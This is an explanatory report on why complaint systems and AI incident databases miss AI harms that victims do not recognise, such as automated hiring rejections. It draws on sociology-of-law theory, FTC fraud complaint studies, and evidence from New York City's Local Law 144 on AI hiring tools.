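# Can complaints and incident reports detect AI harms that victims do not recognise as caused by AI?

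## What has to happen before a hidden AI harm is reported?

Regulators often learn from complaints that a company or public body is harming people. A regulator's complaint form is an example of a passive complaint system, which records harm only when someone chooses to report it. AI incident databases are newer, and collect records of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, whose contributors submit mostly news articles, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Complaint forms and incident databases both depend on somebody noticing a harm and reporting it. This is difficult with many AI systems because people don't see them working. These systems score job applications, estimate whether a borrower will repay, or select which adverts a person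 sees, and the person affected learns the outcome at most.

An imaginary applicant applies to a graduate training scheme that has drawn 10,000 applications for 100 places. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses a recruitment drive of that size as an example in the *Key findings* of its 2026 review of automated hiring. The applicant uploads a CV and completes an online assessment, and software scores both. The ICO explains in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that a score below a set threshold can end an application before a human recruiter reviews it. In this example, the software marks her down for a year she spent caring for a parent, which has no bearing on the job. The next morning, she receives only an email thanking her for her interest.

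Several things have to happen before a regulator can act on her case. She has to suspect that the rejection was wrong, even though 99 in 100 applicants were bound to be rejected anyway, and she has to hold somebody responsible. For her case to count as an AI harm, she or someone else has to work out that software made the decision, and the employer holds the evidence for that. She has to find a body that takes such complaints and write to it. An official then has to file the complaint so that a colleague can find it alongside similar ones.

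Employers believe that wrongful rejections of this sort happen. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues of American, British and German executives. Among those who had recruitment software, more than nine in ten used it to filter or rank applications, and 88% accepted that suitable people are screened out because their CVs do not exactly match the job description. But an executive who knows this in general cannot necessarily identify the applicants affected. Some deployers (the organisations that use an AI system on people, as opposed to the providers that develop it) do not realise that their software is making decisions. The ICO found that many employers had not considered that they were using automated decision-making, so they did not fully inform candidates about it. Many had also not fully checked whether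 the outcomes were biased.

### Naming, blaming, claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), a study of this kind of attrition in the sociology of law, divides the early life of a dispute into three steps. Naming is recognising that an experience was harmful. Blaming is holding another person or organisation at fault for the harm, which turns it into a grievance. Claiming is voicing the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if that party rejects it, even in part, or stalls for long enough.

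Before a harm is named, it is what Felstiner and colleagues called an "unperceived injurious experience". Their example was a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, where some people have cancer and do not know it. Kritzer, building on their account, says that people who come to perceive an injury have crossed a "recognition barrier". Felstiner and colleagues held that most attrition happens early, and that naming may matter more than any later decision. Shipyard workers who installed insulation, for instance, took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once they came to view their breathlessness as a problem. People who blame themselves for an experience are also less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to voice a grievance if they do. A rejected job applicant who concludes that her CV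 was weak, for example, has not recognised an injury.

Unperceived injuries are also hard to count, because a researcher has to identify the injured without relying on what they say, and asking people about symptoms may change what they perceive. Felstiner and colleagues suggested two methods that don't depend on victims' reports. The first was to inspect documents, since a loan contract can be checked for unfair terms whether or not the buyer has noticed them. The second was to compare the expected rate of an injury with the known rate. If 30% of an exposed population would be expected to develop cancer and only 10% know that they are ill, about two-thirds of the cases are unrecognised. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, were more pessimistic about surveys of grievances. They wrote that, however well designed the survey, many unperceived injuries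 "simply have no hope of being recorded". They also thought the boundaries between naming, blaming and claiming were indistinct, which seems fair, since a person may start to feel injured only after finding someone to blame.

Felstiner and colleagues argued that reforms such as waiving court costs or creating small claims courts help people who have already turned an experience into a dispute, and so may widen the gap between them and everyone else. Similarly, a shorter complaint form or a free helpline would not help the imaginary applicant unless she already suspected something was wrong.

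### The six filters

Naming, blaming and claiming lead to a dispute between two parties. To reach an AI incident database, a harm has further to go. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route as a funnel with six filters in sequence:

- **Detection:** the harm occurs and someone could detect it.
- **Attribution:** someone recognises the harm as a failure of an AI system.
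- **Recording:** someone creates a record of the harm, and the record survives.
- **Disclosure and reporting:** the record reaches someone who reports it.
- **Capture:** the database's contributors or software pick up the report.
- **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Detection corresponds roughly to naming, except that someone other than the victim, such as an auditor or a journalist, can detect the harm. Attribution differs more from blaming, because it requires identifying the right kind of cause, in this case an AI system, rather than just any culprit. The AI Incident Database accepts "alleged" harms, but an AI system must still be implicated. The OECD's definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to the harm, directly or indirectly. A message reading "I was well qualified and they turned me down overnight" meets neither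 definition because it does not implicate an AI system.

Mengesha and colleagues describe one harm that is very likely to be recorded and one that is unlikely to be. In the first, a chatbot in the United States produces a shocking output that goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. In the second, a lender in a country where few people speak English uses a model that gives borrowers lower credit scores if they live in particular postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

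### Three kinds of hidden harm

The harms that fail to get through are hidden in different ways, and complaints can do more about some of them than others.

An *unnoticed* harm produces no event for the victim to react to. If an advertising system never shows a job advert to a woman in her fifties, she receives no rejection that she could complain about or keep as evidence. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that people who discriminate tend to reveal it through their attitudes or their organisation's habits, while algorithms give no equivalent signals. Victims may therefore never learn that they were at a disadvantage, and they lack a starting point for a legal claim. Algorithms can also sort people into groups that don't resemble those protected by discrimination law, so victims might not discover the harm even by comparing their experiences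 with those of people of the same age or sex. Complaints are unlikely to reveal harms of this kind.

An *accepted* harm is one where the victim knows the outcome and thinks it legitimate. The rejected applicant is in this position, and perhaps so are many people who are refused visas. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected about 3,200 Reddit posts on Canadian immigration and closely read those about temporary visas, roughly 5% of the total. The posters often wanted to know what they had got wrong, and seldom disputed outright that the refusal was legitimate. One described a friend who declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours and was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, and asked whether that was not enough. Replies in such threads recommended proof of property or a letter from an employer.

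In the Canadian case, the government's triage software sorts applications and can approve an applicant's eligibility, but human officers make every refusal. The posts are therefore evidence of how people respond to an opaque refusal, whether or not software produced it, and people who go to Reddit for advice on reapplying have a reason to concentrate on their own paperwork. People who at first accept a harm can also come to object to it. Felstiner and colleagues mention a Chicago television programme in which a woman described winning damages after a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women telephoned the station afterwards with similar stories.

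A *misattributed* harm is one the victim recognises as wrong but blames on a clerk or a policy. For example, a man might lose his housing benefit because software wrongly matched his records with someone else's income. He might assume that a caseworker lost his payslips and complain about the caseworker. He would then have named the injury, blamed someone and made a claim, and would be wrong only about the cause.

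### Symptom and cause

His complaint can still be useful, because a report can describe a symptom without naming the cause. He can report the date his payment stopped, the reason the benefit office gave, and that he had sent the right documents. An investigator can check all of this against the office's records, whether or not he is right about the caseworker. If forty other people report the same symptom in the same month, one caseworker losing payslips starts to look like an unlikely explanation, even if all forty believe it.

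Canadian visa forums contain data on outcomes that applicants can contribute without knowing that triage software sorts the queue. Das and colleagues found that applicants rarely described the algorithm and mostly described refusals and delays. In one thread, posters compared their waiting times with the official estimate, which had risen from around 210 days to over 390, and one reported a decision after 270 days. Nobody has shown from these posts that the software lengthened anyone's wait.

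Whether a symptom of a hidden AI harm is recorded depends on where the victim reports it. A passive complaint system that asks what happened can record the symptom, but an AI incident database can't until someone attributes it to AI. Misattribution can also mislead the people handling a complaint. If the victim blames a caseworker for a harm that AI caused, an official who accepts that explanation may reprimand the caseworker and close the file.

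### How often people know that AI is involved

The evidence from hiring is that people guess whether an AI system has made a decision about them. The research agency Revealing Reality held focus groups with 33 UK job seekers for *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), a report commissioned by the ICO. Most participants thought automated decisions were common, but none could recall seeing any information about them while applying, and none were certain they had faced one. They relied on clues such as a very quick rejection or identical emails from different employers. Participants in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) also attributed instant rejections to AI.

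The speed of a rejection is a poor clue to whether AI produced it. Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions, for example about the right to work in the UK, and reject automatically on the answer. The ICO does not count this as an automated decision, because the system only enforces a fixed rule. An employer could also hold back a rejection produced by an AI system and send it a week later. The ICO also thought that candidates would know about the tools because their use was self-evident. This seems to conflict with the focus groups, but the two findings are compatible if candidates see the tool but not what it does. One of Revealing Reality's participants, who had to pump up virtual balloons for a graduate job, clearly knew that a computer was running the game but could not tell what it measured.

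We cannot estimate a national figure from 33 people, some of whom the researchers chose for their negative attitudes to automation. Larger surveys ask a slightly different question. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. They found that 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing, but only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether a person will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Someone who has never heard of such a system is unlikely to suspect it when refused a loan or benefits. Respondents most often reported encountering false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%), all harms that a person can in principle see.

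Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. In it, 36% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, 30% between about once a day and several times a week, and 34% less often. When asked what technology first came to mind as AI, 29% named chatbots. No answer related to hiring, lending or benefits reached the 3% Pew required for inclusion in its published chart. These figures measure what people believe, and neither survey checked the answers against the systems respondents had actually encountered. The true rate of correct attribution is therefore unknown, though it is probably low for decisions about loans and benefits.

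### How the filters multiply

A harm is reported only if it passes all six filters, so the pass rates multiply. The table below uses invented rates to show the arithmetic. It compares 10,000 people whom a widely used screening tool wrongly rejects in one year with ten crashes of driverless cars.

| Filter | Rejections: pass rate | Left of 10,000 | Crashes: pass rate | Left of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
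| Detection | 5% | 500 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Attribution | 20% | 100 | 90% | 8.6 |
| Recording | 50% | 50 | 90% | 7.7 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 10% | 5 | 80% | 6.2 |
| Capture | 20% | 1 | 80% | 4.9 |
| Scope | 80% | 0.8 | 95% | 4.7 |

On average, ten crashes produce about five entries in the database, while 10,000 wrongful rejections produce fewer than one. If each rejection reaches the database independently of the others, there is about a 45% chance that the database contains no entry at all. With 1,000 victims, the chance would be 92%. An official who starts out thinking it equally likely that the tool has harmed nobody or 10,000 people should still put the chance of 10,000 victims at about 31% after searching the database and finding nothing. Real cases are not independent, since one newspaper investigation can bring thousands of them into the database together. For the same average number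 of entries, this clustering makes an empty database even more likely.

At the same invented rates, a regulator that accepts complaints describing a symptom without naming its cause would receive 25 complaints (5% of 50% of 10% of 10,000), because the harm only has to be detected, recorded and reported. Twenty of them would not mention software. This assumes that people who cannot name the cause complain as readily as people who can, which is probably optimistic.

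Counts above zero also need interpreting because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes people's readiness to report, exposure (how many people or decisions are subject to the system) and the frequency of harm per exposure. In their case study, they estimated that in 2024 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations with US users. The AI Incident Database held two matching incidents for that year, both suicides. The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. The two figures are also not directly comparable, since a bad reply is much less serious than a death. Most of those conversations presumably produced nothing that anyone would have thought to report.

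## How often do people report harms they can see, and who stays silent?

Most people who know that somebody has cheated or mistreated them never tell an official body. Victims of fraud or open discrimination have often already noticed the harm, whereas the imaginary job applicant would first have to notice that something was wrong. The share of fraud and open discrimination victims who file a report is therefore a rough upper limit on the reporting rate for hidden harms. If only one victim in twenty recognises a hidden harm, and those victims report it as readily as fraud victims report fraud, its reporting rate will be a twentieth of the rate for fraud.

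### How many victims complain

The most detailed figures for fraud come from the United States. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) analysed surveys sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, the victim complained to someone other than family and friends, usually a business involved in the transaction. Of all victims, 30% complained to the seller or manufacturer and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment provider. Only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau (BBB), part of a network of non-profits that take complaints about companies. Less than 1% complained to a state or federal authority.

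Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. Of people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained to somebody, as did 58% of those who paid for something that never arrived. Fewer than 20% of people who bought a fraudulent computer repair complained to anybody. A customer can easily notice a missing parcel but may never find out whether a computer needed repairing. About 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to an agency or a BBB.

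The 4.8% is probably too high as a share of all fraud victims, because people cannot tell an interviewer about an injury they never noticed. Fitzgerald and Dickins warned of this problem in surveys of grievances.

Reporting rates for discrimination are similarly low. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights surveyed 9,604 Muslims in 13 countries in 2021 and 2022. According to its report *Being Muslim in the EU* (2024), 6% of those who had experienced discrimination in the previous year reported it or complained. The rate ranged from 2% in Italy to 21% in Sweden. Most people who kept quiet did not think that reporting would change anything, and only 36% of all respondents knew of an equality body in their country. People reported more conspicuous harms more often. Of those who had experienced racist harassment, 12% reported the latest incident to an official body, as did 30% of those who had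 experienced racist violence.

Knowing where to complain does not seem to be enough to make people report. FRA (2025) found that less than 6% of Roma and Travellers reported discrimination, down from 16% in 2016, although their awareness of equality bodies had improved. Over the same period, the share who felt they had faced discrimination when looking for work rose from 16% to 36%. Ipsos' *Widespread discrimination and intolerance persists across the EU* reports that 88% of ethnic discrimination went unreported in an older and broader FRA survey, which interviewed 25,500 people with an immigrant or ethnic minority background in 2015 and 2016. In the United States, between 6% and 13% of people who experience workplace harassment file a formal complaint, according to a 2016 task force report from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

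Denied health insurance claims are a closer match for algorithmic decisions, because the patient receives a refusal and can challenge it. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers upheld 56% of the denials that people appealed, so an appeal had a fair chance of success. The share of wrongly denied patients who appeal could be well above 1%, because KFF's figure counts claims rather than patients and includes correct denials and small sums.

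Professionals under-report too. A 2006 systematic review by Hazell and Shakir found that, across 37 studies, a median of 94% of the drug reactions that researchers identified by searching intensively never reached official reporting schemes. These schemes rely heavily on doctors and pharmacists, who ought to know that the schemes exist. The 6% reporting rate resembles the figures for fraud and discrimination partly by coincidence, since it is a share of drug reactions and the other figures are shares of people or incidents.

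### Nine lists of victims

All the surveys of victims depend on what people remember about complaining. Complaint records avoid that problem, but they cannot show on their own whether a neighbourhood sends in many complaints because many of its residents are victims or because its victims are unusually willing to complain.

Raval, an economist at the FTC, separated the two in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018) by using nine law enforcement cases in which the agency had the company's customer database. The FTC regarded every customer in these cases as defrauded, so each database served as a list of victims. Raval compared each list with complaints about the same company in the Consumer Sentinel Network, an FTC database that pools complaints from federal and state agencies, BBBs and other organisations. Dividing complaints by victims gives the complaint-to-victim ratio, shown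 here per 1,000 victims.

| Case | Type of fraud | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | Undisclosed | 12.3 million | 0.35 | $40–$90 |
| Ideal | Payday loan applications | 2.0 million | 0.70 | $30–$40 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | 681,000 | 0.95 | $90 |
| WinFixer | Computer security | 304,000 | 3.5 | $60 |
| Platinum | Payday loan applications | 70,000 | 7.3 | $110 |
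| AdvStrategy | Business opportunity | 11,400 | 28.3 | $2,200 |
| Guidance | Business coaching | 6,700 | 28.8 | $1,600–$8,000 |
| PHLG | Money transfers for impostor scams | 2,600 | 109.4 | $500 |
| MoneyNow | Business opportunity | 1,800 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

The nine companies had about 15.4 million victims and 8,959 complaints, or roughly one complaint for every 1,700 victims, a rate about eighty times lower than Anderson's 4.8%. Case B accounts for most of the victims, so it pulls the average down, and Consumer Sentinel does not hold every complaint made to an authority. Many victims may also not have noticed the harm. Ideal bought people's details from payday loan applications and charged them without providing any service. Raval points out that some may not have checked their bank statements, or may have seen the charge without realising they had received nothing for it.

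The ratio broadly rises with the size of the loss, which makes sense if people weigh the effort of complaining against what is at stake. But the way Raval chose the cases probably exaggerates the pattern. Raval required at least 150 complaints per company to have enough data for statistical analysis. A fraud with 1,800 victims, such as MoneyNow, could qualify only if it drew about 83 complaints per 1,000 victims, while Case B would have qualified with about one per 82,000 victims. The frauds with larger losses had fewer victims, so any with a low complaint rate were left out. Frauds that drew almost no complaints were excluded whatever the loss.

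### Who complains less

The Platinum case shows why a list of victims matters. In zip codes where most residents are Black, victims per resident were 2.85 times the national average but complaints per resident were only 1.42 times the average, so victims there complained about half as often as victims nationally. Someone with only the complaints would have seen that these areas were worse affected but would have greatly underestimated by how much.

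In eight of the nine cases, the complaint-to-victim ratio in majority-Black zip codes was 13% to 67% below the national average. In majority-Hispanic zip codes, it was 13% to 49% below the national average in seven cases.

These areas also differ in income, education and age, so Raval fitted a logit model to complaint rates and victim rates together, across 28,604 zip codes and all nine companies. For each demographic characteristic, the model estimates one coefficient for complaints (β_C) and another for victims (β_V). When the characteristic changes from X to Y, the complaint-to-victim ratio is multiplied by:

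exp[(β_C − β_V) × (Y − X)]

If a characteristic raises complaints and victims in the same proportion, the ratio of complaints to victims does not change. As the Black share of a zip code goes from 0% to 100%, the ratio falls by 61%. The same change in the Hispanic share lowers it by 43%. When Raval ran the model on each of the nine cases separately, the effect of the Black share was statistically significant in six and that of the Hispanic share in five. Income mattered less. Doubling an area's median income raised the ratio by 31%.

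Few places in the United States are close to 100% Black, so the 61% figure describes an extreme comparison. Between a zip code that is 5% Black and one that is 55% Black, the same model implies a fall of a little over a third. Raval also knew only the racial makeup of each zip code, not the race of any victim, so the people who complain in a mostly Black zip code may not be Black themselves. In Anderson's surveys of individuals, Hispanic victims were less likely to complain than others, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups overall were not statistically significant. Anderson counted complaints to anyone beyond family and friends, so the surveys could miss a gap in complaints to authorities.

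### Why the gap exists

One possible cause is lack of information. Victims in some areas may be less likely to realise that a company has cheated them, or may not know where to complain. Raval tested this by comparing the five cases with small losses to the three in which victims typically lost thousands of dollars. The argument is that people who lose that much will almost certainly notice and will take the time to find out where to complain. If lack of information were the cause, the gap should therefore shrink as losses grow.

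The gap widened for Black areas. As the Black share went from 0% to 100%, the ratio fell by 52% in the small-loss cases and 80% in the large-loss ones. The gap narrowed for Hispanic areas, from 76% in the small-loss cases to 47% in the large-loss ones. Raval took this as evidence against information as the cause. That seems right for Black areas, but the narrowing for Hispanic areas leaves some room for information to matter. The test also assumes that people with large losses know who is responsible. All three large-loss cases involved people who had paid for help to start a business, and some of them may have blamed themselves when the business failed.

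Another possible cause is distrust of government. But in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, Black and Hispanic respondents were slightly more likely than white respondents to agree that most government administrators can be trusted to do what is best for the country (26% and 31%, compared with 24%). Raval also compared complaints to government agencies with complaints to BBBs, which are private. Across seven cases, the ratio fell with the Black share by 82% for government complaints and 51% for BBB complaints, which is consistent with distrust of government. But the mix of government and BBB complaints varied greatly between cases. In the Ideal case, which had many complaints of both types in balanced numbers, the ratio fell by 70% for government complaints and 63% for BBB complaints. The fall with the Hispanic share was larger for BBB complaints than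 for government complaints.

Language barriers and fear of immigration enforcement do not fit the data well either. If they were the cause, the Hispanic gap should be widest where many residents were born abroad, but Raval found the reverse. As the Hispanic share rose from 0% to 100%, the ratio fell by 57% in areas where 10% of residents were foreign-born and rose by 52% in areas where half were. These estimates are imprecise because areas with many Hispanic residents also tend to have many foreign-born ones, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

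Raval's preferred explanation is alienation, meaning that people who feel excluded from society see less point in helping an institution that mostly serves others. A complaint to the FTC helps build a case against a company and may protect future customers, but the person who makes it often gets nothing. In the General Social Survey, 39% of white respondents said most people can be trusted, against 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Many Muslims in FRA's survey similarly believed that nothing would change. Still, Raval reached this explanation largely by ruling out others and had no measure of how alienated the victims felt in any of the nine cases. The gap was also about as wide in Black areas with a median household income of $100,000 as in those with $30,000.

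### Correcting the counts

Raval used the model to build weights that correct for differences in how often victims complain. The weight for a zip code is its predicted victim rate divided by its predicted complaint rate, scaled so that the median zip code has a weight of 1. The median weight for majority-Black zip codes was 1.97, so a complaint from a typical one would count about twice as much as a complaint from the median zip code. In the Los Angeles area, weights were below 1 in Santa Monica and Malibu and above 2 in South Central and East Los Angeles.

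The weights matter because raw complaint counts can be higher in Black communities even though victims there are less likely to complain. In *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, Raval (2019) examined 7.1 million complaints that Consumer Sentinel received between 2014 and 2018. With other characteristics held constant, an all-Black zip code had 43% more complaints per resident than one with no Black residents, and an all-Hispanic zip code had 37% fewer than one with no Hispanic residents. Complaints per resident depend on how many residents are victims and how many of those victims complain. In Black areas, the larger number of victims more than offset their lower rate of complaining.

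For fraud alone, all-Black zip codes had only 7% more complaints per resident than those with no Black residents. After applying the weights, Raval estimated that they had 161% more victims. All-Hispanic zip codes had 47% fewer complaints but an estimated 6% more victims. The raw counts alone would make fraud seem about as common in Black areas as elsewhere, and much rarer in Hispanic ones. Raval cautions that these estimates extend the results of nine cases to every kind of fraud in the database. Calculating the weights also requires lists of victims, and the methods for estimating reporting rates without such lists need stronger assumptions.

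### The type of complaint matters

The pattern also depends on what people complain about and to whom. Raval found that all-Black zip codes sent 14% more complaints per resident to the FTC than zip codes with no Black residents, and 273% more to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance. Residents of Black areas complain more about financial products at both agencies, but this explains only part of the difference between the agencies. When Raval looked only at complaints about banks, debt collection, credit bureaus and credit cards, all-Black zip codes sent 100% more per resident to the FTC and 276% more to the CFPB.

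It is hard to say whether this counts against the alienation theory, because the figures are complaints per resident and nobody has a list of victims to compare them with. People may also have more to gain from complaining to the CFPB, which forwards each complaint to the company and tries to get the customer a response, generally within 15 days. The bureau suggests that knowledge of how to complain may have spread within some Black neighbourhoods.

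The CFPB's *Consumer complaints throughout the credit life cycle, by demographic characteristics* (2021) divides complaints from 2018 to 2020 by the stage of borrowing they concern. It uses census tracts, which are more precise than zip codes, and counts people instead of complaints, so that repeat complaints from one person about the same problem do not distort the figures. Tracts where over 95% of residents are Black had up to 2.4 complainants per 1,000 residents, about double the number in tracts where 5% are Black. Their residents complained especially often about credit reports. But residents of the tracts with the largest white share complained about loan origination, when people apply for credit, at more than twice the rate of residents of the tracts with the largest Black share.

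The charts behind that comparison show shares of complainants rather than of residents. In the whitest tracts, 8% of people who complained did so about loan origination. This share was 51% lower in the tracts with the most Black residents than in those with the fewest. But the tracts with the most Black residents also had roughly twice as many complainants per resident, so loan-origination complaints per resident may have been about the same in both groups.

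If complaints tracked refusals, African Americans would complain about mortgage applications more than average, because the CFPB notes that in 2019 they were more than twice as likely as the average applicant to be denied a mortgage. The CFPB attributes the higher number of complaints from white and wealthier households to their better access to credit, which puts more of them in a position to have trouble with a new loan. Many loan-origination complaints in 2020 came from people trying to refinance at low interest rates. Someone who is turned down, or who never applies because they expect to be, may not think they have anything to complain about. The bureau warned that differences between communities also reflect which products are available, who uses them, and how ready people are to complain.

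### An easier form

If hassle stops people from complaining, a simpler form should bring in more complaints. On 22 October 2020, the FTC replaced its online complaint form with one that had fewer steps and tailored its questions to earlier answers. The agency did not announce the change in advance, so people who visited just before and just after it saw different forms by chance. Grosz and Raval (2023) used this as a natural experiment in *Hassle Costs and Consumers' Voice*. They fitted separate trends to daily complaints in the 60 days before and the 60 days after the change, then measured the jump between them.

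Online complaints rose by 40%, or by 28% with a simpler version of the trend, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Complaints to the BBBs and the CFPB barely moved, and complaints to the FTC by phone showed no clear change. The number of people visiting the site did not change either, but the share who submitted a complaint rose by four percentage points. The whole increase therefore came from people who would previously have given up partway through.

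The redesigned form did not close the racial gap in complaints. Grosz and Raval estimated each complainant's race or ethnicity from their name, and found that complaints rose by 42% for white people, 44% for Black people and 35% for Hispanic people. On the mobile site, they rose by only 20% for Hispanic people, compared with 38% for white people. Complaints from victims in all-Black areas would have to grow by a factor of about 2.6 relative to everyone else's for those victims to complain as often as victims in areas with no Black residents. After the redesign, complaints from Black people grew by a factor of about 1.01 relative to those from white people.

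The simpler form helped only people who had already found the website, as Felstiner and colleagues' argument about small claims courts would suggest. The same limit applies to AI tools that draft a complaint for the user. The redesign also brought in less serious cases. Grosz and Raval estimated that 14% of the additional complainants reported losing money, compared with 23% of those who would have complained anyway. Their estimate assumes that the new form did not change how existing complainants answered, which is questionable because it asked different questions. Even if every other channel had also gained 40%, Anderson's 4.8% would have risen only to 6.7%.

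### From fraud to algorithmic decisions

The stakes in hiring are much higher than a $40 charge, so Anderson's average may be too low for applicants who realise that software has wrongly rejected them. The rate for MoneyNow was higher, at 144 complaints per 1,000 victims. In the invented example in the previous section, 500 of 10,000 wrongly rejected applicants suspected that something was wrong. At Anderson's average rate, 24 of them would complain to an authority, and at MoneyNow's rate 72 would. At the rate for Case B, most likely none would. But rejected applicants have less to gain from complaining than people who have lost money, since a complaint is unlikely to get them the job. This is a reason to expect a figure towards the lower end.

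The frauds that most resemble algorithmic decisions involve what economists call credence goods, products whose quality the victim cannot judge even after receiving them. Raval's study of communities gives several examples. Clients of a fraudulent psychic may keep believing in the psychic, members of a pyramid scheme may blame their losses on their own lack of ability, and people who take a useless supplement may recover naturally and credit the supplement. Similarly, a rejected applicant cannot see how the software scored her or how the other candidates did.

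Few victims of fraudulent weight-loss products complain, even when there are many victims. Anderson's report on the FTC's 2011 survey estimates that 5.1 million Americans bought such a product that year, which made this the most common fraud covered, ahead of fraudulent prize promotions with 2.4 million victims. Yet across the three surveys, less than 1% of weight-loss victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. At that rate, fewer than 51,000 of the 2011 victims would have complained, and an official who ranked frauds by number of complaints could easily have placed weight-loss fraud below much rarer ones.

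Whether the racial gap carries over to algorithmic decisions is unknown. If alienation causes it, there is no obvious reason for it to be limited to fraud. The FTC has also suggested that victims stay silent because they are embarrassed at having been tricked, but this would matter less to someone refused by a lender's software. If the gap did carry over, complaints could suggest that the wrong group is being harmed more. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects people from all-Black areas at twice the rate of people from areas with no Black residents. If the complaint-to-victim ratio were 61% lower in the all-Black areas, they would send 22% fewer complaints per applicant (2 × 0.39 = 0.78), and the tool would appear to treat their residents slightly better.

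Raval's method for detecting this would be difficult to apply to hiring or lending. In the nine fraud cases, every customer was a victim, so a customer database was enough to identify them. An employer's records list everyone the software rejected, but most of those rejections may have been correct. To find the victims, somebody would have to reassess the applications or test the software, which would reveal the harm without any complaints. Weighting complaints also can't recover harms that nobody reports, because an area with no complaints counts as zero whatever its weight.

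## Does telling people about the algorithm make complaints work?

If people don't complain because they don't know that software judged them, an obvious remedy is to tell them. New York City has tried this in hiring. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to notify candidates before certain software assesses them and to publish statistics on how the software treats different groups. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023 and received two complaints in the first two years.

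### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". Before an employer uses one, an independent auditor must have tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must identify the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for an alternative, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

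The bias audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that assesses 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 men and 40 women. The impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, which here is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

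The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and takes complaints through an online form. According to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, people can report an employer that used a tool without having it audited, without posting the results or without giving the required notices. These are all breaches of procedure, so an applicant who received a proper notice has nothing to report under this law, even if the tool rejected her unfairly. An applicant who received no notice may have grounds to complain, but she would have to learn from somewhere else that the employer used a tool.

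### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The department's rules cover a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. This means the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work test 30% each, while the other weights all three equally. Applicants can't see the weights, and the two employers may reject nearly the same people, but the law covers only the first employer's use of the software.

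In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied what this discretion means for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any audits or notices the search had missed. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

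These figures are not a rate of lawbreaking, because an employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have hidden an unfavourable result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and another had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent after a person applies. Most employers in their sample hire Cornell graduates.

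Gerchick and colleagues found more audits in a longer search. After hundreds of hours, they had collected 116 audits published by 31 organisations by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although, according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law's definition.

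### Two complaints in two years

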